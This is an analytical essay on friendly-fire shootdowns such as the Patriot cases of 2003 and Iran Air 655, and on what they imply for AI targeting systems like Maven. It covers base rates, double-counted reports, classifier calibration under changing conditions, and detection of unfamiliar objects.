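IFF failures contributed to at least three of the four investigated shootdowns, each at a different point in the process. Better transponders would have helped only the Tornado, which probably could not send a reply. The Vincennes crew attached a reply to the wrong aircraft, and the Gettysburg did not reliably display the replies it received.

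Classification errors are a less general cause of shootdowns than the Patriot cases suggest. Broad classification criteria clearly contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but on the Vincennes, crew members misreported measurements that the system had made correctly. The Gettysburg falls between these cases, since its display lacked the information that would have marked the jets as friendly, and the crew took them for the threat they were expecting.

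In the table, "shared error" means that one mistake spread to several people or units, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

| Case | Classification logic | IFF | Missing links | Shared error | Human misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Very broad missile criteria fitted a descending jet | Undetected fault on the jet; Mode 1 codes not loaded at the battery | Battery had only a radio relay to its headquarters | None reported | Crew believed a wrong symbol, as their training had taught them |
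| F/A-18C, 2003 | Disputed: misclassified jet or false track | Unclear; a false track could not have replied | None reported | Two batteries and a command center reinforced one another | Director overlooked that "ready" meant automatic fire, according to Hawley |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Recorded flight data were correct | Crew credited the airliner with a military reply, probably from another aircraft | No radio contact with the airliner | The F-14 report influenced later reports | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending |
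| Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets labelled "unknown", then taken for cruise missiles | Intermittent faults on the ship, unknown to the operators on duty | Link 16 outages and unacknowledged messages | Common belief that IFF and Link 16 were working | Captain misjudged the information he had |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Under investigation | Under investigation | Unknown | Possible, if the pilot fired within sight of the jets |

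## Which mechanisms carry over

Several writers have already used the Patriot shootdowns as a warning about military AI. Kelsey Atherton, a military technology journalist, argues in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that the Army set up its Patriot batteries for heavy missile attacks that never came. Instead, the sky filled with allied aircraft, and crews who had learned to trust the system were unable to question it. Branko Ruzic, a defense analyst, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) that the 2003 failure lay in a single battery, but he expects a misclassification inside an AI model to spread through sensor networks and command chains before anyone has time to stop it.

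Ruzic overstates the contrast. The broad missile criteria that fitted the Tornado were part of Patriot's programming, so other batteries probably had them too. His main example is also invented: an AI system labels an allied convoy hostile with 92 percent confidence. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) uses a real case, the three F-15Es, but says we may never know whether software, people or both were at fault.

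The analogy is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Where hostile objects are rare, many of a classifier's alarms are false, even if the classifier is good.
2. People pass on a label without the grounds for it.
3. People and software count reports that share a source as confirmation of each other.
4. The people who approve targets defer to the label.

If all four premises are true, many wrong labels will reach people who cannot inspect the evidence, think that other reports confirm the label, and then approve the target. In *AI Safety* (2019), Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organization CNA, offers the F/A-18C shootdown as an example of deference, writing that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation without independently checking the information he had. But how an operator behaves with seconds to decide is a poor guide to how a staff behaves with days, so the premise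 about deference needs separate evidence from slower decisions. The other three premises depend much less on speed.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

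Patriot's two wrong engagements amount to about 0.005 percent of the sorties but 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US batteries. The first figure matters to a pilot about to take off, and the second to someone deciding whether to trust a decision to fire. Hawley (2007) says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the 18 percent prompted the Army to ask for his study. For only one in 20 engagements to be wrong, with the same nine missiles engaged, Patriot could have made only about one mistake per 87,000 sorties. It made one per 20,500, so it would have needed to be about four times as reliable.

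The number of sorties also understates the opportunities for error. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the same aircraft could pass several of them, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Patriot's only assigned role in that war was against missiles, so a crew had no good reason to fire at any of those aircraft. The obvious way it could happen was if an aircraft was mislabeled as a missile.

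Engagements include only the alarms that ended in a shot. The television station CBS-11 reported that Patriot batteries had hundreds of false missile tracks in 2003. If so, false tracks outnumbered the nine real missiles by more than 20 to 1, and crews, commanders or software rejected nearly all the false ones. The count warrants some caution, because the station also reported that both downed jets had appeared as ballistic missiles, which contradicts the RAF Board's account of the Tornado.

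In the 1991 Gulf War, the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile, was briefly zero. According to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon account, Patriot batteries in the Kuwait theater began reacting to false targets on January 18, two days before the first real missile attack there. Every missile alarm in those two days was therefore false. But the soldiers believed missiles were coming at them, and a wartime Army document recorded that Patriots had intercepted a Scud on January 18. Most reports did not correct the error until after the war. A unit that fires at nothing and suffers no damage can easily record a success, so an organization may not learn how often its system is wrong.

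The same arithmetic applies to targets on the ground. Suppose a model examines 100,000 objects in a region, of which 1,000 are real targets. It detects 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It will nominate 900 real targets and 990 objects that are not targets. The model has classified almost 99 percent of the objects correctly, yet more than half of its nominations are wrong.

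In general, the share of nominations that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. When *p* is small, almost everything the model examines is a possible false alarm, so *f* has to be below roughly *p* × *d* before most nominations are right. In the example, that means a false alarm rate under about 0.9 percent. For nine nominations in ten to be right, it would have to be about 0.1 percent.

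These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published such rates for Maven as it now runs. The example assumes that the model classifies each object once, that every ordinary object is equally likely to be misidentified, and that nobody has yet reviewed the results. It also treats the whole region as one pool, which is the assumption most open to challenge.

Staffs usually run a detector where other intelligence places the enemy, and they exclude areas they know to be civilian. This filtering raises the base rate before the model runs, which can change the result completely. Engineers can also set a stricter threshold, so that the model misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. The table shows how these changes affect the example.

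| Situation | Right nominations | Wrong nominations | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Stricter threshold: 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 700 | 99 | 88% |
| Filter removes 90% of ordinary objects at random and no targets | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| Filter removes 90% of ordinary objects, but mostly ones the model would never have flagged, leaving 800 false alarms | 900 | 800 | 53% |
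| Four-fifths of the real targets already destroyed, no filter | 180 | 990 | 15% |

The two filters remove the same number of objects but have very different effects. Excluding empty desert and ordinary cars does little if the model wouldn't have mistaken them for launchers anyway. To be useful, a filter has to remove lookalikes such as fuel trucks and construction cranes, but these tend to be in the same places as the real targets, since military areas have plenty of trucks.

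The last row shows a problem that gets worse as a campaign succeeds. Destroying real targets lowers the base rate, so a model with unchanged error rates produces a list with a larger share of false targets in the fourth week than in the first. A staff can limit this by recording which nominations it has already rejected, but new lookalikes will keep turning up. A commander who learned to trust the list early on may not notice that it has become less reliable.

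Reviewers can also reject a nomination before it leads to a strike, so the 48 percent is not a forecast of wrong strikes. If they reject 90 percent of the wrong nominations in the starting case and keep all the right ones, 900 right and 99 wrong remain. But most of the accuracy then depends on the reviewers, and Patriot's developers relied on people in much the same way. Hawley found that the developers expected operators to make up for known problems with track classification and never tested whether operators could.

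The base-rate premise carries over to broad searches of large areas, but it is weak when a staff examines a short list of sites they already had good reason to suspect.

### Labels without their grounds

A label is useful because it leaves out detail. A planner cannot review the sensor data behind every symbol on a map. But leaving out detail becomes dangerous when that detail would have shown that the label was wrong.

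Some of that information concerns the object itself. In the fratricides Lewis analyzed, someone in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but that information did not reach the shooter. The Defense Science Board describes a third Patriot fratricide from 2003, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The battery's soldiers knew it was friendly, but the aircraft's crew took it for an enemy missile site. Lewis's finding is less damning than it sounds, because somebody in a force of many thousands nearly always knows, and the shooter has to find out who in time.

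People also need to know how reliable the source of a label is. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that this information did not reach operator training or procedures, and that crews still believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Similarly, the Defense Science Board says that IFF Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. A crew that knew about both problems would have been less confident in what the same screen showed.

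The same thing happened with a ground target in Nangarhar Province, Afghanistan, where US aircraft attacked a wedding party by mistake and caused dozens of civilian casualties. Lewis writes that the strike relied on a single earlier report from a technical source, which nobody rechecked before the attack. This case is closer to Maven's work than the Patriot cases are, because the report had time to become outdated. An air defense track is seconds old, but a ground target may stay on a list for weeks while people move in and out of the building.

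Software can reduce this loss without exotic technology, which is the best objection to the premise. A crew talking over a radio relay could pass on little more than a conclusion, but a digital platform can attach the images, intercepts, dates and model versions to each label and let anyone with access open them. Ruzic wants displays to show when the sensors last updated, which coalition partners contributed, which signatures are unverified, and when the model's training data was last checked against current conditions.

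Storing the grounds for a label does not mean anyone will read them. A user who has to open six files to check one target will check few targets in an hour. The grounds are also left behind whenever somebody copies the label into a slide, a message or a written brief. To prevent this, the platform would have to attach the record of sources to every copy, including copies that leave the platform.

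Even a complete record can be attached to the wrong object. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes "misassociation", in which a force applies correct information about a military target to civilians. A surveillance crew may follow a vehicle carrying combatants, lose it in traffic and pick up a different one without noticing. One unit may also hand a target over to another, which then looks at the wrong house. Checking the label's provenance would not reveal either error, because the sources would be excellent but describe another vehicle or house. Someone would have to check whether this is still the same object.

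The premise therefore carries over as a risk that design can reduce but not remove. It is also the risk a buyer can test most directly, by picking a target on the screen and asking the operator to show the supporting evidence and how old each piece is.

### Reports that share a source

People reasonably become more confident when a second report agrees with the first, but how much more confident they should be depends on whether the second report could have disagreed.

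Bayes' rule makes this exact. In its odds form, for two reports,

*odds after the reports = odds before × LR*₁ *× LR*₂

where *LR*, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of getting a report if the object is a real target, divided by the probability of getting it if the object is something else. The second ratio has to take account of the first report. If the two reports are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, we can use the second report's ordinary ratio. If the second report only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and it changes nothing.

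An object has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 of being a real target, and each of two reports about it has a likelihood ratio of 100 on its own. If the reports are independent, the odds become 1/1,000 × 100 × 100, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds become 1/1,000 × 100, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. An analyst who mistakes the repeat for an independent report will be about 91 percent sure that the object is a real target when the probability is about 9 percent.

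Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose both sources always report a real target, and each raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other objects. The table shows what happens as the second source becomes more likely to repeat the first one's false alarms.

| Chance that the second source repeats a false alarm | Second likelihood ratio | Probability of a real target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 91% |
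| 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 17% |
| 100% (pure repetition) | 1 | 9% |

If the second source repeats just one in ten of the first source's false alarms, the probability falls from 91 percent to 50. Two sources can therefore disagree often enough to seem independent and still provide far less confirmation than people think.

Data fusion has its own version of this mistake, called double counting. Suppose station A estimates a launcher's position with a typical error of 100 meters and sends the estimate to station B. B has not detected the launcher but sends the estimate back as its own. If A treats the message as a new measurement and averages the two, it will calculate an error of about 71 meters, which is 100 divided by the square root of two. After counting the same measurement ten times, it will calculate about 32 meters, although no sensor has measured the launcher again. The software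 may then reject a correct new detection because it falls outside an error margin that is too small, and open a second track for the same launcher.

Engineers have two standard remedies. One is to track source lineage, so that each estimate carries a list of the observations that went into it. Before combining two estimates, the software divides out whatever they have in common:

*combined odds = odds at A × odds at B ÷ odds from the shared evidence*

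In the example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, one report raises each analyst's odds to 1 to 10. If both analysts used the same report, their shared evidence also gives odds of 1 to 10, so the combined odds stay at 1 to 10. If they used independent reports, they share only the prior odds, and the combined odds are 10 to 1. The formula is correct in both cases, provided the lineage is complete.

The other remedy is a conservative fusion rule, for use when nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. Ordinary fusion of two independent position estimates adds up their precision:

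1/*V* = 1/*V*ᴀ + 1/*V*ʙ

where *V* is the variance, the square of the typical error. A widely used conservative rule, covariance intersection, gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/*V* = *w*/*V*ᴀ + (1 − *w*)/*V*ʙ

When two estimates are equally precise, the combined estimate is no more precise than either one, so repeating a message can't create false precision. A similar rule for labels averages the log odds, which would leave the two analysts' combined odds at 1 to 10. That is right if they used the same report, but if their reports were independent, the probability should be 91 percent and the rule gives 9 percent. A command in a hurry may not be willing to discard that much real confirmation.

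These remedies support the main objection to the premise. Engineers have known about double counting for decades, so a well-built platform might handle repeated reports better than people talking over a radio. Different kinds of sources can also provide real confirmation because, for example, an image model and a radio receiver are unlikely to be wrong about a launcher for the same reason.

But lineage only covers data that the software tracks. If an analyst copies a fused label into a report, a system that takes in text may treat the report as a new source. Lineage can also miss shared methods. If two satellites take separate pictures of the same truck and one detector processes both, it can make the same mistake twice.

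The premise is therefore true of people and of badly designed fusion systems. How far it is true of Maven depends on engineering details that are not public.

### What the two 2003 cases suggest about sharing

The Tornado shootdown seems to show a need for more data sharing, because the battery was so poorly connected. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the whole air defense system. It wrote that the links and software for systems such as Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft to exchange data and match their tracks were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board noted that people assume these exchanges are routine.

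The RAF Board judged that a fuller picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew, but nobody could test that. If the wider network had also relied on IFF, a jet with a dead transponder might have been "unknown" there too. Another kind of evidence could have helped, such as a flight plan or a radar track long enough to show that the jet was flying like an aircraft. Time also matters. The RAF Board says the crew had about a minute, but Hawley's 2007 report puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to call somebody in a minute, but in ten seconds they would have needed a friendly label already on the screen.

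In the F/A-18C case, sharing reports seems to have done harm, because each report made the other units more confident. According to a press account of Central Command's findings in the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command center, which then designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the jet, took it for a missile and concluded that it was under attack.

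The three units that agreed did not have three independent sources. A Patriot command center works from its batteries' data, so its agreement added little or nothing. The second battery had its own radar, so its agreement was stronger evidence. But it used the same kind of radar and classification software as the first, so the software could have misread the jet's flight path at both batteries.

If Postol is right about interference between radars, the batteries were even less independent, because the second battery might have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. Nobody has shown that such interference happened on April 2.

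In Hawley's later account, an order to ready the launchers set off automatic fire, which makes the effect of the shared reports less certain. He described the jet as misclassified in 2007 and did not describe a false track until 2017. But even if nobody meant to fire, the tactical director had a reason to ready the launchers, and agreement between units may have strengthened that reason.

The two cases are consistent if sharing helps only when it brings in evidence that could have contradicted the label and recipients can tell that the evidence is independent. A flight plan for the Tornado would have met these conditions, because it did not depend on how Patriot's software interpreted a descent. The command center's agreement about the F/A-18C did not meet them, because the center would probably have agreed whether the battery was right or wrong.

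A repeated report does harm when the analyst gives it full weight. An analyst who recognized the repeat would assign it a likelihood ratio of 1 and lose nothing. Independent evidence can also be wasted if the analyst mistakes it for a copy. Analysts can test a confirming report by asking whether it would have looked different if the first report had been wrong.

Sharing also requires systems to match their tracks, which creates new chances for error. After 2003 the Army added a fire coordination center to the Patriot battalion to give the people making firing decisions a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could have. In a 2006 test of new software that included this center, Hawley's team still saw fratricides, as well as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost connections. Connecting more units was therefore not enough to prevent fratricides, but the test crews were poorly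 trained, so the results do not show that the center was a bad idea.

### The case that AI will reduce misidentification

People also make plenty of errors without AI. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that foundation models, large models that can do many tasks, could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian harm. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI could help militaries improve their record, though she wants people to remain accountable.

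Lewis and Ilachinski make the most detailed case. CNA has analyzed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In about half the cases in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken civilians for valid targets. The forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a valid target. More precise weapons do not help when forces have misidentified the target.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would warn when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following, when people have entered the target area, or when a building carries a red cross or red crescent. It could also compare the images used to estimate civilian casualties with newer ones and point out what has changed.

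This contradicts the analogy less than it first seems to. Lewis himself uses the F/A-18C to warn about excessive trust in machines. The alerts he and Ilachinski propose give reasons to stop, whereas a nomination gives a reason to strike, so the base-rate problem is less dangerous for an alert. If most warnings about civilians are false, the usual result is a second look or a missed opportunity, not a strike on the wrong people. Operators would still learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false, so the error rate matters here too.

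An alert, like any other second report, also has to be independent of the original error. If it uses the model that made the mistake, or looks up the same outdated record, it will probably agree with the label. The school in Minab shows how specific the check has to be. If Central Command's preliminary assessment is right, the building had become a school long before the strike. Comparing two recent sets of images would have shown no change, because it was already a school in both. A person or a program would have had to compare the images with the old map.

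## Learned classifiers whose confidence is hard to read

The RAF Board could call Patriot's missile criteria too broad because somebody had written them down.

A learned classifier has no such list. In training, software feeds labelled images into the model and adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels. Few of these numbers correspond to anything a person would recognize, such as a length or a shape. To find out which images the model will label as launchers and which as fuel trucks, people have to run images through it and look at the results.

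Militaries accept classifiers whose confidence is hard to read because it is very hard to write workable rules for recognizing a tank in a photograph. A learned model also scores each detection, so staff can review the highest-scoring ones first. Engineers can measure its error rates on thousands of labeled images and retrain it if it does badly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how Maven's models were poorly adapted to Ukraine, snow and tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight.

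The models can also be better than people at detecting civilians. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice the man, while Maven detected him in less than a second on the same video.

A detector's score usually concerns classification, not identification. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The detection was correct whoever was in the vehicle, so even a perfect score for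 "vehicle" would not have been enough to decide whether to attack.

### What 95 percent should mean

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80 percent of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 nominations marked 95 percent. About 50 of them are wrong if the model is calibrated, but about 200 are wrong if its true accuracy at that score is 80 percent. The display looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out what a sample of the objects really were. A check of 50 random nominations would turn up two or three errors in the first case and about ten in the second.

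The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) defines by sorting predictions into bins according to their confidence:

*ECE* = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*acc*ₘ − *conf*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *N* is the total number, *acc*ₘ is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and *conf*ₘ is their average confidence. For the overconfident model above, all 1,000 nominations fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95|, or 0.15.

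A low ECE can hide overconfident nominations. If engineers add 9,000 objects to the same model's test, mostly trees and houses, and its confidence about those is accurate, the ECE falls to 0.015 even though the nominations are as overconfident as before. A commander therefore needs the calibration error for high-scoring nominations of each target type, not for all the objects tested.

### When conditions change

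Engineers often correct a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, for example, they divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. This works if later images resemble that set. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of research on detectors in new settings, a model may become overconfident or underconfident in a new setting, by amounts that vary with class, object size and region. Engineers can't easily correct this without labelled images from that setting. In a war those labels come late, if at all, because someone must first establish what each object was.

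The most obvious change is in how things look. A model trained on tanks in sand may rely on contrast and shadows that differ in snow. Its accuracy drops, but its confidence may not, because nothing in training linked snow to mistakes.

A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration, even if every launcher and every truck looks just as it did in the tests. To correct a score for a new base rate, multiply its odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old:

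*new odds = score odds × (new base odds ÷ test base odds)*

Suppose the model was calibrated on a test set in which half the objects were launchers. A score of 95 percent then means odds of 19 to 1 that an object is a launcher. In a region where one object in 100 is a launcher, the base odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 99. The screen would still show 95 percent for an object with about a 16 percent chance of being a launcher.

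Finally, the correct label for an object can change in war even when its appearance doesn't, as when an army starts moving ammunition in ordinary trucks or a former barracks becomes a school. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) argues that a classifier stays calibrated when its inputs change, as long as predictions with the same score are right equally often in the old setting and the new one. Its method does not cover cases in which the link between appearance and correct label changes.

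Public experiments on fused overhead imagery are rare, and none tests a military targeting system. One of the closest is *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which tested models that combine optical and radar images to assign a class to every pixel. It compared their confidence with their accuracy in cloudy and cloud-free areas. An earlier model, DCSA-Net, was mostly underconfident, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about seven percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.0745). Another, MCANet, often assigned high confidence to wrong answers. Some of the strongest models were consistently overconfident under cloud, where adding radar should help most because radar penetrates cloud. The paper's own model stayed close to calibrated, so overconfidence under cloud isn't inevitable. But the model's designers ran the comparison, and labelling pixels is a different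 task from finding launchers.

In driving research, too, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that when engineers calibrate a vehicle's trained object detectors on familiar conditions, the correction fails in unfamiliar ones. The paper lists heavy rain and snow as examples of difficult conditions.

### Objects the model has never seen

Many classifiers turn their raw scores into confidence with a function called softmax:

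*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

where *zᵢ* is the raw score for class *i* and the sum covers every class the model knows. The results always add up to 100 percent, so the confidence is a share divided among known classes.

Suppose a model classifies objects as launchers, trucks or cranes, and gives a real launcher raw scores of 8, 4 and 3 for those classes. Softmax, the function that converts raw scores to confidences, gives "launcher" 97.6 percent. Now suppose a piece of farm machinery matches none of the classes well and gets raw scores of 3, −1 and −2. The confidence in "launcher" is again 97.6 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and these are the same. Engineers can add a class for "none of these", but the model has to learn that class from examples too, and no training set contains every object the model might encounter.

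Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class are especially difficult. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), which studies such objects, concludes that high confidence does not show there is enough evidence to accept the class.

One remedy is to use the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. A measure called energy does this by taking, in effect, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. The result is about 8 for the launcher and 3 for the farm machinery, so a threshold between those values would separate the two.

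Real models separate the two groups much less cleanly. *Open Horizons* (2025) tested how well several measures distinguished familiar from unfamiliar classes in three general-purpose image models. In the table, "correct ranking" is how often the measure scored an unfamiliar object as stranger than a familiar one, where guessing would give 50 percent. "Familiar objects lost" is the share of familiar objects the system rejected when it was set to reject 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

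| Model | Measure | Correct ranking | Familiar objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 60% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 65% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Softmax confidence | 66% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Energy | 71% | 85% |
| CLIP | Softmax confidence | 84% | 40% |
| CLIP | Energy | 87% | 38% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of measure. With CLIP, two more elaborate measures ranked about as well as energy, but with the other two models they did little better than guessing. CLIP was trained on a very large and varied set of captioned images, so newer models with even broader training may do better still.

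The false alarm rate is still high. Suppose a list contains 900 objects of familiar types and 100 of unfamiliar ones. With CLIP and energy, the system would catch 95 of the unfamiliar objects but also set aside about 338 familiar ones. A staff with time to check all 433 by hand might accept that, but one in a hurry might adjust the threshold to get fewer warnings.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *RS-OOD* that existing methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs are poorly suited to overhead imagery because labelled data are scarce, scenes contain objects at many scales, and conditions vary widely. They report better results from a model that combines images with text and needs few labelled examples.

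Unfamiliar images are also not always the ones a model gets wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained classifiers on altered versions of synthetic radar images, then tested them on the unaltered synthetic images, real radar images, real radar images from a different viewing geometry, non-radar pictures, and random noise. A separate algorithm rated how far each set departed from the training data, but its ratings did not correlate well with the classifiers' accuracy. An alarm for unusual inputs may therefore flag images the model classifies correctly and miss some that it gets wrong.

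### Declining to answer

Air defense crews have long had the label "unknown". The equivalent for a learned model is to abstain, which means it withholds a label unless some measure of its reliability passes a threshold. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes abstention in terms of coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk, the expected error on those answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

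Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee by returning a set of possible labels, such as "launcher or crane", instead of one. Engineers use labelled calibration images to make the sets large enough to include the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. A staff could then send every object with more than one possible label to a person.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images represent the ones that come later. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it held for test images like the calibration set but failed when the inputs changed, or when researchers resampled the same images to change the mix of classes. A bombing campaign changes that mix every day as it destroys targets. Engineers can restore the guarantee by collecting a new calibration set for each setting, if they have the time and the labels.

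Even a valid guarantee about a model's error rate holds only on average. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) warns that errors can collect in conditions for which there are few data, and proposes measuring in advance how much of the expected operation will take place in such conditions. Suppose a model guaranteed to have a 5 percent error rate mislabels 18 of 900 objects in desert and 32 of 100 in snow. Its overall error rate is 5 percent, but a unit working in the snow gets a wrong label nearly a third of the time.

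Before a strike, planners need to know that nobody else is in the area, and they might take a lack of detections to mean that it is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no probability that an area is empty. With their scores used as a substitute, the expected calibration error (ECE) for areas of 1,000 pixels was 0.99, close to the worst possible. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one, reduced it to 0.002. But for areas of a different size, the calibration was again about as bad as without any correction.

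Multiplying a model's probabilities for individual pixels can't give the probability that a whole area is empty. If the model gives each of 1,000 pixels a 99.9 percent chance of being empty, multiplying gives only a 37 percent chance that they all are. This calculation treats the pixels as independent, but predictions for neighboring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

### Scores along a chain of models

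*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how military decision support can combine vision models that recognize objects, models that analyze signals, and language models that write briefings. Each step can leave out some of the uncertainty in the previous step's output.

Suppose a detector is 95 percent sure that an object is a launcher. Matching software is 90 percent sure that an intercepted radio signal came from it, and another model is 85 percent sure that the signal belongs to an enemy unit. If each figure is calibrated and assumes that the earlier steps were right, the probability that all three are right is

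0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.73

If a display shows only the detector's score of 95 percent, the user will probably apply that number to the whole claim, "enemy launcher", when it applies only to "launcher".

Thresholds also lose information when the software passes on only the most likely class. If the detector gives "launcher" 62 percent and "crane" 31 percent, the next model receives only "launcher", and nothing prompts it to check for signs of a construction site. If a language model then writes, "A launcher is parked beside the warehouse," the reader can't see that the detector was uncertain, although no step made an obvious mistake.

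Language models may also add confidence of their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on how they express uncertainty. In one from 2023, the models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent and stayed near the maximum regardless of the quality of their explanations. Those models are now old, but 2025 research still found that models tend to sound decisive rather than express doubt. Another 2025 study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe, which would be a problem in a targeting brief.

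*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models chose poorly calibrated hedging words by default, but improved with explicit instructions or further training. On a set of factual questions, a small model trained this way did better than strong alternatives, including asking for a confidence number. But people understand words such as "likely" differently, so even a well-chosen hedge can mislead a reader.

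A simpler safeguard is for the software to copy the original scores, including the one for the runner-up label, into a fixed part of every brief, where the language model can't rephrase them. Public descriptions of Maven do not show whether it does this.

### The 60 percent figure for Maven

Many articles state that Maven is about 60 percent accurate. The figure comes from Bloomberg reporting in February 2024, two years before the Iran war. The Kyiv Independent relayed it that spring, reporting that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed closer to 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, says that the people in the comparison were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasized deserts, which would explain the trouble with snow.

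Neither summary specifies how many images were in the test, how hard they were or what counted as a correct identification. The number seems to be the share of tanks that Maven recognized. If so, it does not measure the share of Maven's nominations that are right, which also depends on false alarms and the base rate. If a model finds 60 percent of the 1,000 real targets among 100,000 objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects, 38 percent of its nominations are right. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent, 86 percent are right.

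A later article on the Iran war in Developments Today changes what the figure means. It presents 60 percent as Maven's overall targeting accuracy in that campaign, so that two in five targets contained serious errors. It presents 84 percent as the accuracy of analysts working on the same targets, and extends the 30 percent figure from snow to poor light, cloud and enemy countermeasures. All three numbers date from 2024, before the campaign, and it is hard to believe that a new assessment produced the same ones. The article also mentions a 2021 Air Force study in which an earlier targeting model displayed 90 percent confidence but was right only 25 percent of the time. That would be severe miscalibration, but the article does not name the study.

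Other published figures measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early figure from Defense One, and Kraus and The Economist's review take theirs from Manson's book.

| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% accurate | People, vehicles and building types in drone video, a week into the first combat trials | Trajectory Magazine |
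| More than half wrong | Detections in Somalia, early in the program | Kraus |
| 70%, falling to 30% | Success rates in Afghanistan and then in the Philippines, where the background was jungle | *Point, click, destroy* |
| About 60%, or 30% in snow | Correct identification of a tank, reported in 2024 | Kyiv Independent |
| Ten per square kilometer | Wrong detections in Ukraine, long after Maven's introduction there | *Point, click, destroy* |

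The 80 percent accuracy figure and the "more than half wrong" figure date from about the same time, and both could be true even of the same model if real targets were rare. The rate per square kilometer is the most useful of these numbers for planning, because planners can use it to estimate reviewers' workload. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometers would give reviewers 10,000 wrong detections to reject.

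The drop in accuracy from Afghanistan to the Philippines is the best public evidence that a change of setting hurts Maven's models. But none of these figures compares Maven's stated confidence with its accuracy, so they can't show whether its confidence scores fell too.

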